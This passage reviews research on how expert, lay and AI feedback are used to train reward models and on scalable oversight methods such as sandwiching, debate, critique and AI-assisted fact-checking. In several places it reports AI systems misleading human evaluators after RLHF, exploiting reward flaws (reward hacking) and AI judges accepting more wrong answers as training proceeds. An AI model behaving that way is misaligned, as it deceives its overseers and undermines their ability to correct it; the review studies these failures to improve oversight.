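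They estimated β by telling people which reward to pursue and watching how well those people pursued it, which resembles using gold questions. In a study with seven people, the estimates improved learning from demonstrations on a deliberately awkward interface. The estimates made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

Liu and colleagues report that their method remained stable when they deliberately overstated β. But they used the overstated values only to select questions and annotators, so the test provides little evidence about the harm from misinterpreting the answers.

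### Deciding whether to ask at all

Barnett and colleagues' algorithm always asks somebody, and every answer is free. In practice experts charge for their time, and a system may have to stop doing useful work while it waits for feedback. Freedman and colleagues included both costs in a model called the hidden utility bandit, which they published in its final form in May 2026. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The model has three main parts:

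- **Items** are possible outcomes. Each has a fixed utility, or reward, that the system cannot observe.
- **Arms** are the actions open to the system. Each arm produces items with fixed but unknown probabilities.
- **Annotators** can compare two items. Each has a β and charges a fee, and they all share the same utilities.

At each step, the system either pulls an arm or asks an annotator. Pulling an arm earns the utility of the resulting item, but the system observes only the item, not its utility. Asking earns nothing and may cost a fee. The aim is to earn as much utility as possible over time, with later utility counting for less.

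In Freedman and colleagues' main example, a system recommends a conference to a student each day, and the student reads one paper from that conference. Benchmark papers have a relevance of 5 and theory papers have a relevance of 1. The table shows the average relevance of each conference's papers if application papers have a relevance of 8 and if they have a relevance of 6.

| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Average if application = 8 | Average if application = 6 |
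|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Application papers are the most relevant in both cases, but the best conference changes from ICLR to ICML, so knowing the order of the items is not enough to choose the best action.

We can use these numbers to see when asking is worthwhile. Suppose scores of 8 and 6 are equally likely, and a professor could settle the question in a day. Without asking, the system should recommend ICLR, for an average of 5.8 a day. With the answer, it could average 5.9. Asking therefore gives up 5.8 today and gains 0.1 on each later day, so without discounting it takes 58 days to make up the loss.

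A system that considered only today's relevance would never ask. Barnett and colleagues' rule wouldn't help either, because it is designed only to make the reward accurate, regardless of how the information will be used. Planning over future steps lets the system compare the points lost by asking with the later gains. If each day counts 1% less than the one before, all the later days together are worth 9.9 points, which justifies asking. If settling the question took two days, the system would lose 11.5 points to gain 9.8, so it shouldn't ask.

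Choosing the annotator who offers the most information per dollar does not fully solve the problem. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how models learn from people's corrections to images, notes that ranking options by their ratio of benefit to cost is not generally optimal over several steps.

Freedman and colleagues' method, active teacher selection, keeps probabilities for the possible utilities and for what each arm produces. Before each step, it simulates many sequences of actions, questions and answers, and estimates how much utility each would earn. At the end of each simulated sequence, it assumes the system will keep pulling whichever arm looks best by then. With enough simulations, its choice approaches the best one, but the researchers have no guarantee of how close it gets with limited computing time.

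### Estimating β from repeated comparisons

The method requires each annotator's β. Freedman and colleagues propose estimating it by asking everyone to compare the same pair many times. The log-odds of a correct choice equal β times the gap between the two options. If one person is right 73% of the time and another 55%, their log-odds are 1.0 and 0.2, so the first person's β is five times as large. If we also know that the gap is 2 points, their β values are 0.5 and 0.1.

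People who remember their earlier answer may look more consistent than they are. An annotator who never errs on the pair has infinite log-odds, so we can't use the pair to tell a β of 20 from a β of 50. If a lay annotator misses an important fact about this pair, the estimate may not apply to any other pair.

The researchers tested the procedure on two simulated annotators with β values of 0.01 and 1, rescaling the estimates so that the larger was always 1. They call the result accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.061, but this means a typical error of about 0.25, or about 25 times the smaller β.

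### Simulated professors and vaccine trials

Freedman and colleagues tested active teacher selection on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. Three simulated professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The professors charged nothing, so asking one meant only giving up that day's recommendation.

The researchers compared active teacher selection with methods that mixed questions with random recommendations for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then settled on one conference. Active teacher selection achieved the highest discounted relevance and estimated the utilities most accurately. The 100-step and 200-step methods recommended the best conference about as often, but they spent more time exploring and achieved lower discounted relevance.

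However, the fixed schedules queried only the professor with β = 0.01. Even at a gap of 7 points, the largest in the example, this professor is right only 52% of the time. Active teacher selection could query the near-perfect professor, which probably explains part of its lead.

A second comparison isolates the effect of choosing the annotator. When the system could decide when to ask but was assigned a professor at random, it usually failed to identify the best conference. Choosing the professor clearly matters when two of the three are useless or nearly so. But the experiment doesn't show that less reliable annotators are useful. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the professor with β = 0.01 could help reveal the size of a gap. However, the system would need tens of thousands of this professor's answers to tell a gap of 3 from a gap of 1, because the professor's accuracy would be 50.75%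 in the first case and 50.25% in the second.

In a separate test, raising the professors' fees made the system ask less often. It then took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

The second application was a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines. The arms were two vaccines and no vaccine, the items were patients' symptoms, and the annotators were three kinds of test.

| Test | Price | Cost in the simulation | β |
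|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | $1.20 | 0.006 | 0.36 |
| Antigen test | $42 | 0.21 | 1.32 |
| RT-PCR test | $62 | 0.31 | 2.54 |

Choosing arms at random without ever testing earned slightly more reward on average than active teacher selection, but could not identify the best vaccine. The fixed schedules identified it but ran too many expensive tests. Active teacher selection identified it with few tests.

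The random method earned more reward partly because of how the researchers calculated it. They discounted later rewards, so the reward lost to early tests weighed heavily. They also counted only utility earned during the trial, although the main reason to find the best vaccine is to protect people who receive it afterwards.

The simulation is a weak test of the trade-off between cost and accuracy. The paper says that it multiplied prices by 0.05, but the costs in its table match a factor of 0.005. At that scale an RT-PCR test costs 0.31, while a step without treating anyone forgoes at least 5 points on average, so the prices hardly matter. The β values correspond to accuracies of about 59%, 79% and 93% when the utility gap is one point. But the gap between having no symptoms and having a fever is 7.5 points, at which even the survey, the cheapest test, would be right 94% of the time. Unless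 the code rescales the utilities, the survey was much more accurate in the simulation than the real data would suggest.

Both applications had only three items, whereas a language model can produce an almost unlimited number of outputs. Freedman and colleagues expect that a neural network reward model would require approximations instead of their exact calculations. No human experts took part, and the simulated annotators never disagreed about values. Each also had the same β for every question, so sending clinical questions to one doctor and statistical questions to another would not have helped.

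The researchers also warn that biased estimates of β could lead a system to stop asking people from particular groups. This mistake might be hard to correct, because the system would then collect little new evidence about how reliable those people are.

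## What does expert feedback add when language models are trained?

To isolate how much expert labels improve a trained model, researchers could give experts and crowdworkers the same pairs of outputs, instructions and amount of time. They could then train one reward model on each set of labels and score both against gold labels from a third source. Such comparisons are hard to find, and Jha's study of MultiPref did not include one.

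*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made a related comparison between researchers' labels and AI labels. Two PhD researchers and three AI models rated 2,000 AI-written research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. They then used 80 requests kept out of training to measure how often each reward model ranked two ideas in the same order as the researchers had.

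| Source of the training ratings | Accuracy on researcher 1's choices | Accuracy on researcher 2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each researcher's ratings predicted the other's choices better than any AI model's ratings did. The two researchers may have shared knowledge that the AI models lacked, but there are other possible explanations for the result. The researchers rated how much they liked each idea on a five-point scale, while the AI models scored qualities such as novelty and feasibility, and Gu and colleagues added up those scores. The reward models trained on AI ratings also received a literature review that the others did not. The requests ranged from machine learning to medicine and law, so the researchers were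 probably not experts in all of these fields. The test measured taste rather than correctness, and no lay people rated the ideas.

Gu and colleagues also used the reward models to train small idea generators. One researcher preferred their own generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. Both results could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not judge ideas from generators trained on the AI models' ratings, so we don't know whether the human labels led to better ideas.

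### Gains from tools and filtering

Experts often have more time, better tools and clearer instructions than crowdworkers, and these can improve labels even when expertise stays the same. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this effect while building a family of reward models from public comparison data. They had the same annotators check three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set. The table gives average scores on tests of how often a reward model picks the better answer.

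| What the annotators could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new human labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The notes, search engines, AI models and a detailed protocol | 74.2 |

The same people therefore added 0.4 points under the first set of conditions and 3.2 under the last. The three sets of pairs differed slightly from the start, which could account for up to 0.6 points. The benefit of the notes is thus uncertain, but the benefit of the full protocol is too large for these differences to explain. The experiment does not separate the effect of the tools from that of the instructions or any extra time.

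Correcting labels automatically can also help. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a reward model on the existing human labels from Anthropic's assistant project and OpenAI's Reddit project. They then reversed every label that contradicted the reward model's prediction, without any person reconsidering it. This changed 25% of the labels in the first dataset and 20% in the second. On Anthropic's data, a language model trained on the altered labels beat a baseline 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the originals. On the Reddit data, the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%. An AI judge decided these comparisons. Researchers who compare cleaned expert data with uncleaned crowd data could easily mistake such a gain for an effect of expertise.

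The Skywork project did not test what specialists would have added. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not be experts in every kind of mathematics and coding problem. They thought that unless a developer paid for expensive experts, using AI models with tools was the only practical way to judge pairs that only a specialist could judge.

They report that people without AI tools matched the project's human-checked labels on 81% of objective questions. AI models alone matched them on 75%, and AI models guided by people and by similar human-checked examples matched them on 93%. But the annotators who produced the project's labels had used AI tools, so this comparison probably favours the methods that included AI.

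### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

In routing, an AI judge labels most pairs and people label those it has probably got wrong. Xu and colleagues' method does this in four steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
3. They keep the labels with the strongest agreement, reverse those with the strongest disagreement, and send the next most doubtful pairs to people.
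4. They train a new reward model, counting each human label four times, and repeat the process.

Sorting works because a reward model learns the most common patterns in the labels. If GPT-4o usually prefers accurate summaries, an occasional choice of an inaccurate one will conflict with that pattern.

With human labels for 6% of Anthropic's data, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With 7% of the Reddit data, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of randomly chosen human labels produced about a sixteenth of the gain on Anthropic's data and about a fifth on the Reddit data.

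In the experiment behind the 6–7% figure, the small set of human labels and the full set came from the same source. When the method called for a human label, the researchers looked it up in the existing data, which already included the reversals described above. The figure therefore doesn't show how many expert labels would be needed to replace a full set of crowd labels. The reversals probably also raised the accuracy figures, because labels that one reward model has corrected should be easier for another to predict. Those corrections relied on all the human labels, so a developer who had collected only 6% of the labels could not have made them.

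This method's main weakness for the expertise problem is that it can miss consistent errors. Suppose GPT-4o always prefers a confident answer with the wrong drug dose. The reward model will learn that preference and agree strongly with the labels, so people will review few, if any, of these pairs. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the labels with the strongest agreement, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 of Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons. If 1% of the pairs contained the dosing error, one or two might appear in the sample, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the mistake.

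The Skywork method is better able to find consistent errors because it compares the reward model's predictions with human-checked labels. For each human-checked pair that the reward model gets wrong, the method finds up to eight similar unchecked pairs. It finds fewer for pairs that the model gets right but is uncertain about. AI judges then label the new pairs, using instructions that include similar human-checked examples. This can correct a consistent error if the human-checked set contains an example of it and the annotator noticed the error.

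Human guidance made a large difference in this project. After eight rounds, the full method scored 83.0, compared with 74.5 for a version that used only AI judges and a reward model to filter and correct the data.

### A few accurate labels or many cheap ones

Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the Skywork data for about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents each. To show how a developer might spend $50,000, Liu, Zeng and colleagues assume that a human-checked label costs 50 cents, an AI label guided by human examples 5 cents, and an automatic check of an existing label 1 cent.

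Buying 100,000 human-checked labels would use the whole budget. They also suggest buying 50,000 human-checked labels and 500,000 guided AI labels, then automatically checking several million more, but the first two items already cost $50,000. The following split would fit the budget:

| Type of label | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human-checked | 50,000 | $25,000 |
| AI, guided by human examples | 200,000 | $10,000 |
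| Automatically checked | 1,500,000 | $15,000 |

The best split depends on what kinds of mistakes the cheap labels contain. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that AI labels matched human votes on 68% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Suppose AI labels are right 68% of the time and human-checked labels 90%. If the AI errors were independent, a majority vote of 11 AI labels would also be right about 90% of the time and would cost 55 cents. But at the correlation Kohli measured between AI judges, 11 judges are equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes, so the money would be better spent on one human-checked label at 50 cents.

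It is usually better to spread cheap labels over many different pairs than to buy several for each pair, because a reward model can average out random mistakes across similar pairs. In the Skywork project, however, adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced almost no improvement. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only 290,000 checked pairs outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

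Specialist labels cost much more than 50 cents each. Recruiters offer experts in condensed matter physics $170 an hour. At that rate, a five-minute judgement costs about $14, and $50,000 would buy roughly 3,500 of them. It makes sense to reserve such labels for gold questions and for pairs on which cheaper annotators probably make the same error.

Dataset names can be misleading about who supplied the labels. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* uses a test set called Expert, which is named for its sophisticated, specialised questions rather than for who judged the answers.

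### Criteria written by experts and applied by AI

Experts can also write down what a good answer should contain and let an AI model do the grading. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers, works this way. It contains 5,000 realistic medical scenarios and 48,000 criteria, and GPT-4.1 scores the answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, so an answer can lose points for dangerous advice. OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It uses conversations written by physicians and several levels of physician scoring, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*.

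Using AI to grade answers could spare experts a lot of work. For *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical test, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 141 physicians prepare 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Grading the 11 models they tested on every case takes 825,000 decisions, which an AI grader can make without further work from the physicians. *ClinConsensus* was built to test models, but a developer could use the same kind of score as a reward. That would spare experts even more work, because training produces far more answers to grade.

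The wording of a criterion affects how much the grader needs to know. In the earlier example of the positive screening test, a criterion might require "the correct chance of disease". The grader would then have to do a calculation that many clinicians get wrong. If the criterion instead stated that the chance is about 9%, the grader would only have to check the answer for that number.

A mistake in the criteria can do more damage than a mistake in a single label, because the grader applies the criteria to every answer. A doctor who wrongly believed the chance was 90% might write that figure into the criterion, and training would then reward the error. If the criteria omitted a dangerous drug interaction, an answer that ignored it would lose no points.

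The weight given to each criterion also matters. ClinConsensus counts all criteria equally, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge does not reflect how serious different errors are. An answer that meets 20 criteria but omits a warning about a fatal overdose would score higher than one that meets 19 and includes the warning.

Long lists of criteria may also reward thoroughness more than good judgement. When physicians answered 285 of the cases, other physicians found that their answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. GPT-5.1 graded the AI models' answers and found that they met between 40% and 52%. The models may have given better answers, but the graders were different, and a physician may have good reasons to mention only the most important points. Zheng and colleagues used the physicians' average to set a threshold of ten criteria, below which an answer earns nothing.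 However, an answer can reach the threshold without meeting the most important criterion.

The AI grader may misapply even good criteria. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors' assessments about as often as doctors agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the grader would stay accurate once a model was trained to satisfy it. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Wang, AI judges accepted more wrong answers as training went on.

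Expert labels can help here by training the grader. Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 physician decisions about whether answers met particular criteria. They used it as a second grader alongside GPT-5.1, which was stricter and had not been trained on the physicians' decisions.

### A reward model for legal answers

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage. Four AI models answered each question using sets of legal passages. Half of these sets left out the passage needed to answer the question, and in those cases the right response was to say that the passages did not contain enough information.

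An AI judge then labelled the 2,400 answers. When the passages were sufficient, it checked whether each answer attempted the question, stuck to the passages, agreed with the reference answer and included the essential qualifications. The researchers compared answers on these points in that order and kept 1,220 pairs with a clear winner. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model preferred the better legal answer after DPO training on different data. The general pairs tested similar skills outside law.

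| Training data | Accuracy on legal pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General pairs | 67.6% |
| General and legal pairs | 66.0% |
| Legal pairs, adjusted for length | 81.8% |
| General pairs and length-adjusted legal pairs | 84.9% |

The original legal pairs helped less than the general ones. One problem was that refusals were much shorter than attempted answers, so the model could learn to judge by length. The researchers rewrote the refusals and the rejected answers to make their lengths more similar, and accuracy rose by about 20 points without any new legal expertise.

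The improvement carried over to US law, but unevenly. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%, largely because the model stopped answering "yes" to almost everything. On bar exam questions, which require more complex legal reasoning, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, a change that could be due to chance. The training seems to have taught the model to check answers against a supplied text more than to reason about law.

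No lawyers checked the AI judge's labels. Labels from other AI judges led to the same winner for 91.7% of the pairs, but those judges could have the same legal misunderstandings. Franzone and colleagues recommend that legal experts review a representative sample. The study also had no comparison set written by people without legal training, so it cannot show how much the experts' questions and reference answers contributed.

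## Can AI assistance help non-experts judge as well as experts?

Expert labels are expensive, so developers would like non-experts to reach similar judgements with help from an AI system. Methods for this are part of scalable oversight, which means keeping human supervision accurate on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. But a system that helps people can also mislead them, as Wen and colleagues' models did after RLHF.

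### The sandwiching test

To find out whether assistance works, researchers need tasks that non-experts cannot judge alone but whose answers someone else can check. In 2021, Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who check the results only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, and clinicians would then assess it. People supervising a system that surpassed every expert would be in a similar position to these non-experts, except that nobody could check their work.

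*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first such test. It used gold labels, the known correct answers, in place of experts, and participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant. One group answered 100 four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. Another group answered 100 four-option questions from QuALITY, a reading test with stories of about 5,000 words. This second group had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

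| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did much better than people alone or the model alone, but still fell short of the expert estimates. Participants asked the model for individual facts before asking for an answer, asked separately whether each option was true or false, and requested quotations they could look up in the story.

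The results come from only eight people. Each group originally had five members, but Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each because they scored too well alone (84% and 89%) to count as non-experts on the task. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it. Even when the group's weighted vote on an MMLU question reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

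### Did people catch the model's errors?

A person can score well with a model's help without being able to tell when the model is wrong. Someone who knows 43% of the MMLU answers and guesses the rest would score about 57%, like the participants working alone. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right on 57% of those questions, they would score about 76%, almost exactly the assisted result. The model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard, so participants may have done more than accept its answers when they didn't know, but the score alone doesn't show that they did.

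Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the MMLU data in *Confirmation bias* and found some support for this explanation. Participants were less likely to be right when their conversation with the model went beyond one turn. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern gives little reason to think careful cross-examination helped. Selective deference also becomes less useful as models improve, because people know fewer things that the model doesn't.

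Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants would rarely know the answer. They gave 192 people two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each person had four questions, and the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of them. People were 55% accurate before talking to the model and 71% accurate afterwards. They would have scored 75% by always accepting its initial answer.

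Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had initially got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants found contradictions in the model's claims or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Those methods may fail with a model whose mistakes are consistent.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a more structured way to expose errors. The usual procedure has four steps:

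1. Two copies of an AI system receive opposing answers to defend.
2. They present arguments and reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds.
3. A judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer.
4. If the debate is part of training, the winning system receives the reward.

The method assumes that refuting a false claim is easier than defending it convincingly. In the earlier example of two programs, the debater defending the safe one could point to the security hole in the other. The judge would then only have to confirm that the hole exists, which should be easier than finding it.

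*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in a study with 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. One group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that defended an assigned answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

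The rise after debate was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was not much better than guessing. The percentages match 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it, and guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time. Part of the rise may be due to the debate group starting unusually low by chance, since it began 10 points below the adviser group and finished 9 points above it. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate in groups did not improve accuracy.

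An earlier study found a smaller improvement from a higher starting point. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 over several sessions, with help from AI debaters that could cite sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people whose general views matched the scientific consensus, those who read debates were 15.2 percentage points more accurate at the end than those who consulted an adviser. About half of that gap came from the adviser making people less accurate.

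An adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat, but a real assistant usually gives the answer it rates most likely to be correct. In the study by Carro and colleagues, five commercial AI models, all weaker than the debaters on standard tests, were 85% to 93% accurate before reading any debate. A person who copied the answers of any one of these models would have done far better than the people who judged debates. Copying is unsafe if the model may be dishonest, which is the situation debate is meant for, but the debates still seem to have conveyed only a small part of the information the models had.

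Debate can also fail because a judge responds to how an argument sounds. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Manipulative styles of argument, such as needless jargon, shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had selected debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller.

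Another problem is the growing gap in ability between judges and the systems they supervise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in strength. But success fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger. Training with debate may help somewhat. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues gave the first evidence that it reduces reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, compared with standard training on AI feedback.

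### Critique

In critique, one AI system examines an output and lists possible faults, and a person decides which are real and how much they matter. The critic can be a copy of the system that produced the output. Critique assumes that people can recognise a fault once the critic points it out, even if they could not have found it themselves. In terms of Xing's model, a good critique raises β for a comparison by making the difference between the outputs easier to see.

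*FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people who saw AI critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. It cautions that such tasks are simpler than those where finding a flaw takes deep knowledge of a field. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code, outperformed individual people, but that teams of people and CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

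False alarms are a particular problem for lay annotators. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a serious error, and a critic objects to 8 of those and to 18 of the 90 sound answers. Only 8 of its 26 objections are correct. An expert could dismiss the other 18, but a lay annotator who believed all 26 would reject 18 sound answers and only 8 flawed ones. A more cautious critic would raise fewer false alarms but would probably miss more errors. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) instructs human critics to concentrate on errors that affect the final judgement, which reduces trivial objections but not mistaken ones.

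Recchia and colleagues tested a related kind of help in a second experiment. They showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, and asked them to research each for about 20 minutes. Half also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These participants were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for the others and 75% for GPT-4. Experts judged that only about 40% of the checking questions were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

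Doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. They may have treated evidence for any of its claims as evidence for its conclusion, which would be a form of confirmation bias. Ten other people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers were also 73% accurate on average. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, were more accurate than all 106 people who had seen the answers. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that seeing an AI's answer first can make some people less accurate than they would otherwise be.

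### Fact-checking with AI help

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how to combine people and AI when the two make different mistakes, which is called human-AI complementarity. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate. Carefully selected human raters provided the gold labels.

The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured the AI's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. If confidence was above 62%, they used the AI's verdict. Otherwise, they used a majority vote of people.

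| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the doubtful cases | 89.3% |
| AI, with people judging the doubtful cases using AI-selected evidence | 91.3% |

The gain in overall accuracy from sending cases to people equals the share sent multiplied by the difference between the people's accuracy and the AI's on those cases. People judged 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total. They were 71.3% accurate on these sentences and the AI was 60.5% accurate, so the gain was 1.6 percentage points. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

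They also tested nine kinds of assistance on the doubtful cases, each with a different group of people. The most effective kind showed only search results and selected quotations. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that chance could explain.

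Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, which means trusting a system more than it deserves. Showing two opposing sets of reasoning, a short form of debate, avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the AI was right, possibly because people ignored the arguments.

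Practice could explain part of the 91.3% result, because the people who used the evidence may have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, practised people without assistance helped the combined system reach 90.3%. By then, evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer would therefore need to keep testing an assistant as its users gain experience.

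### When the AI is confidently wrong

Like the routing of preference labels, the fact-checking system leaves the AI's confident mistakes unreviewed. The figures from Jain and colleagues imply that the AI made about 236 errors and that people saw only about 111 of them. The system automatically accepted the other 125, so even if people had judged every doubtful sentence perfectly, overall accuracy could not have exceeded 93.5%.

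If the AI is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, sending people the cases it is least confident about is no better than choosing cases at random. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined lay people with GPT-5-mini on questions about reading, reasoning, factual knowledge and deception. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Across all the questions, the model was 68.9% accurate, people were 49.9% accurate, and the best combination was 69.3% accurate. The study was too small to establish whether the 0.4-point gain was real.

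People had fewer chances to help in this study, because the majority vote was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks where the two were more evenly matched. Across 3,957 items, groups of three people were 62.5% accurate and the AI was 65.3% accurate. They made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. But the researchers could not find a reliable rule for choosing between them. They tested 260 configurations and picked the best rule for each with hindsight, but accuracy still averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

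Assistance made people's mistakes more like the AI's. In one condition, people saw three possible answers from an AI, each with a short argument, in random order. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, barely different from that of unassisted people. But on questions the AI got wrong when it answered alone, they were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unassisted people. In another condition, the AI split each task into parts and suggested answers to most of them. Overall accuracy was 64.5%, higher than without help, but accuracy on questions the AI got wrong alone was again much lower, at 21.8% compared with 36.2%.

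Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. They suggest showing people evidence instead of verdicts, or asking for a judgement before offering advice. Neither method would help with confident errors unless the developer also sent some confident answers to people.

### Deference and missing expertise

Overall accuracy can fail to show whether people are supervising a model or merely agreeing with it. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time. An annotator who always accepts its answer is also 75% accurate but catches none of its errors. A second annotator who is right on 80% of the AI's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones has the same overall accuracy but catches most of the errors. A reward model trained on the first annotator's labels would learn nothing beyond the AI's answers.

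Comparing people's accuracy with the accuracy of simply accepting the AI's answer is therefore a useful first check.

| Experiment | What people lacked | People with help | Accepting the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | Time to read the story | 76.8% | 59.2% |
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | Subject knowledge | 75.4% | 57.2% |
| Jain and colleagues, doubtful sentences | Evidence about the claim | 84.5% (majority vote) | 60.5% |
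| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Knowledge of law, medicine or Lojban | 71% | 75% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | Knowledge of the topic | 57.6% | 85% to 93% (other models) |

The MMLU result passes this check, but selective deference could explain it. The fact-checking result is stronger evidence of good judgement, because the people who saw only the evidence did not know the AI's verdict and still did better than the AI on cases where its confidence was low.

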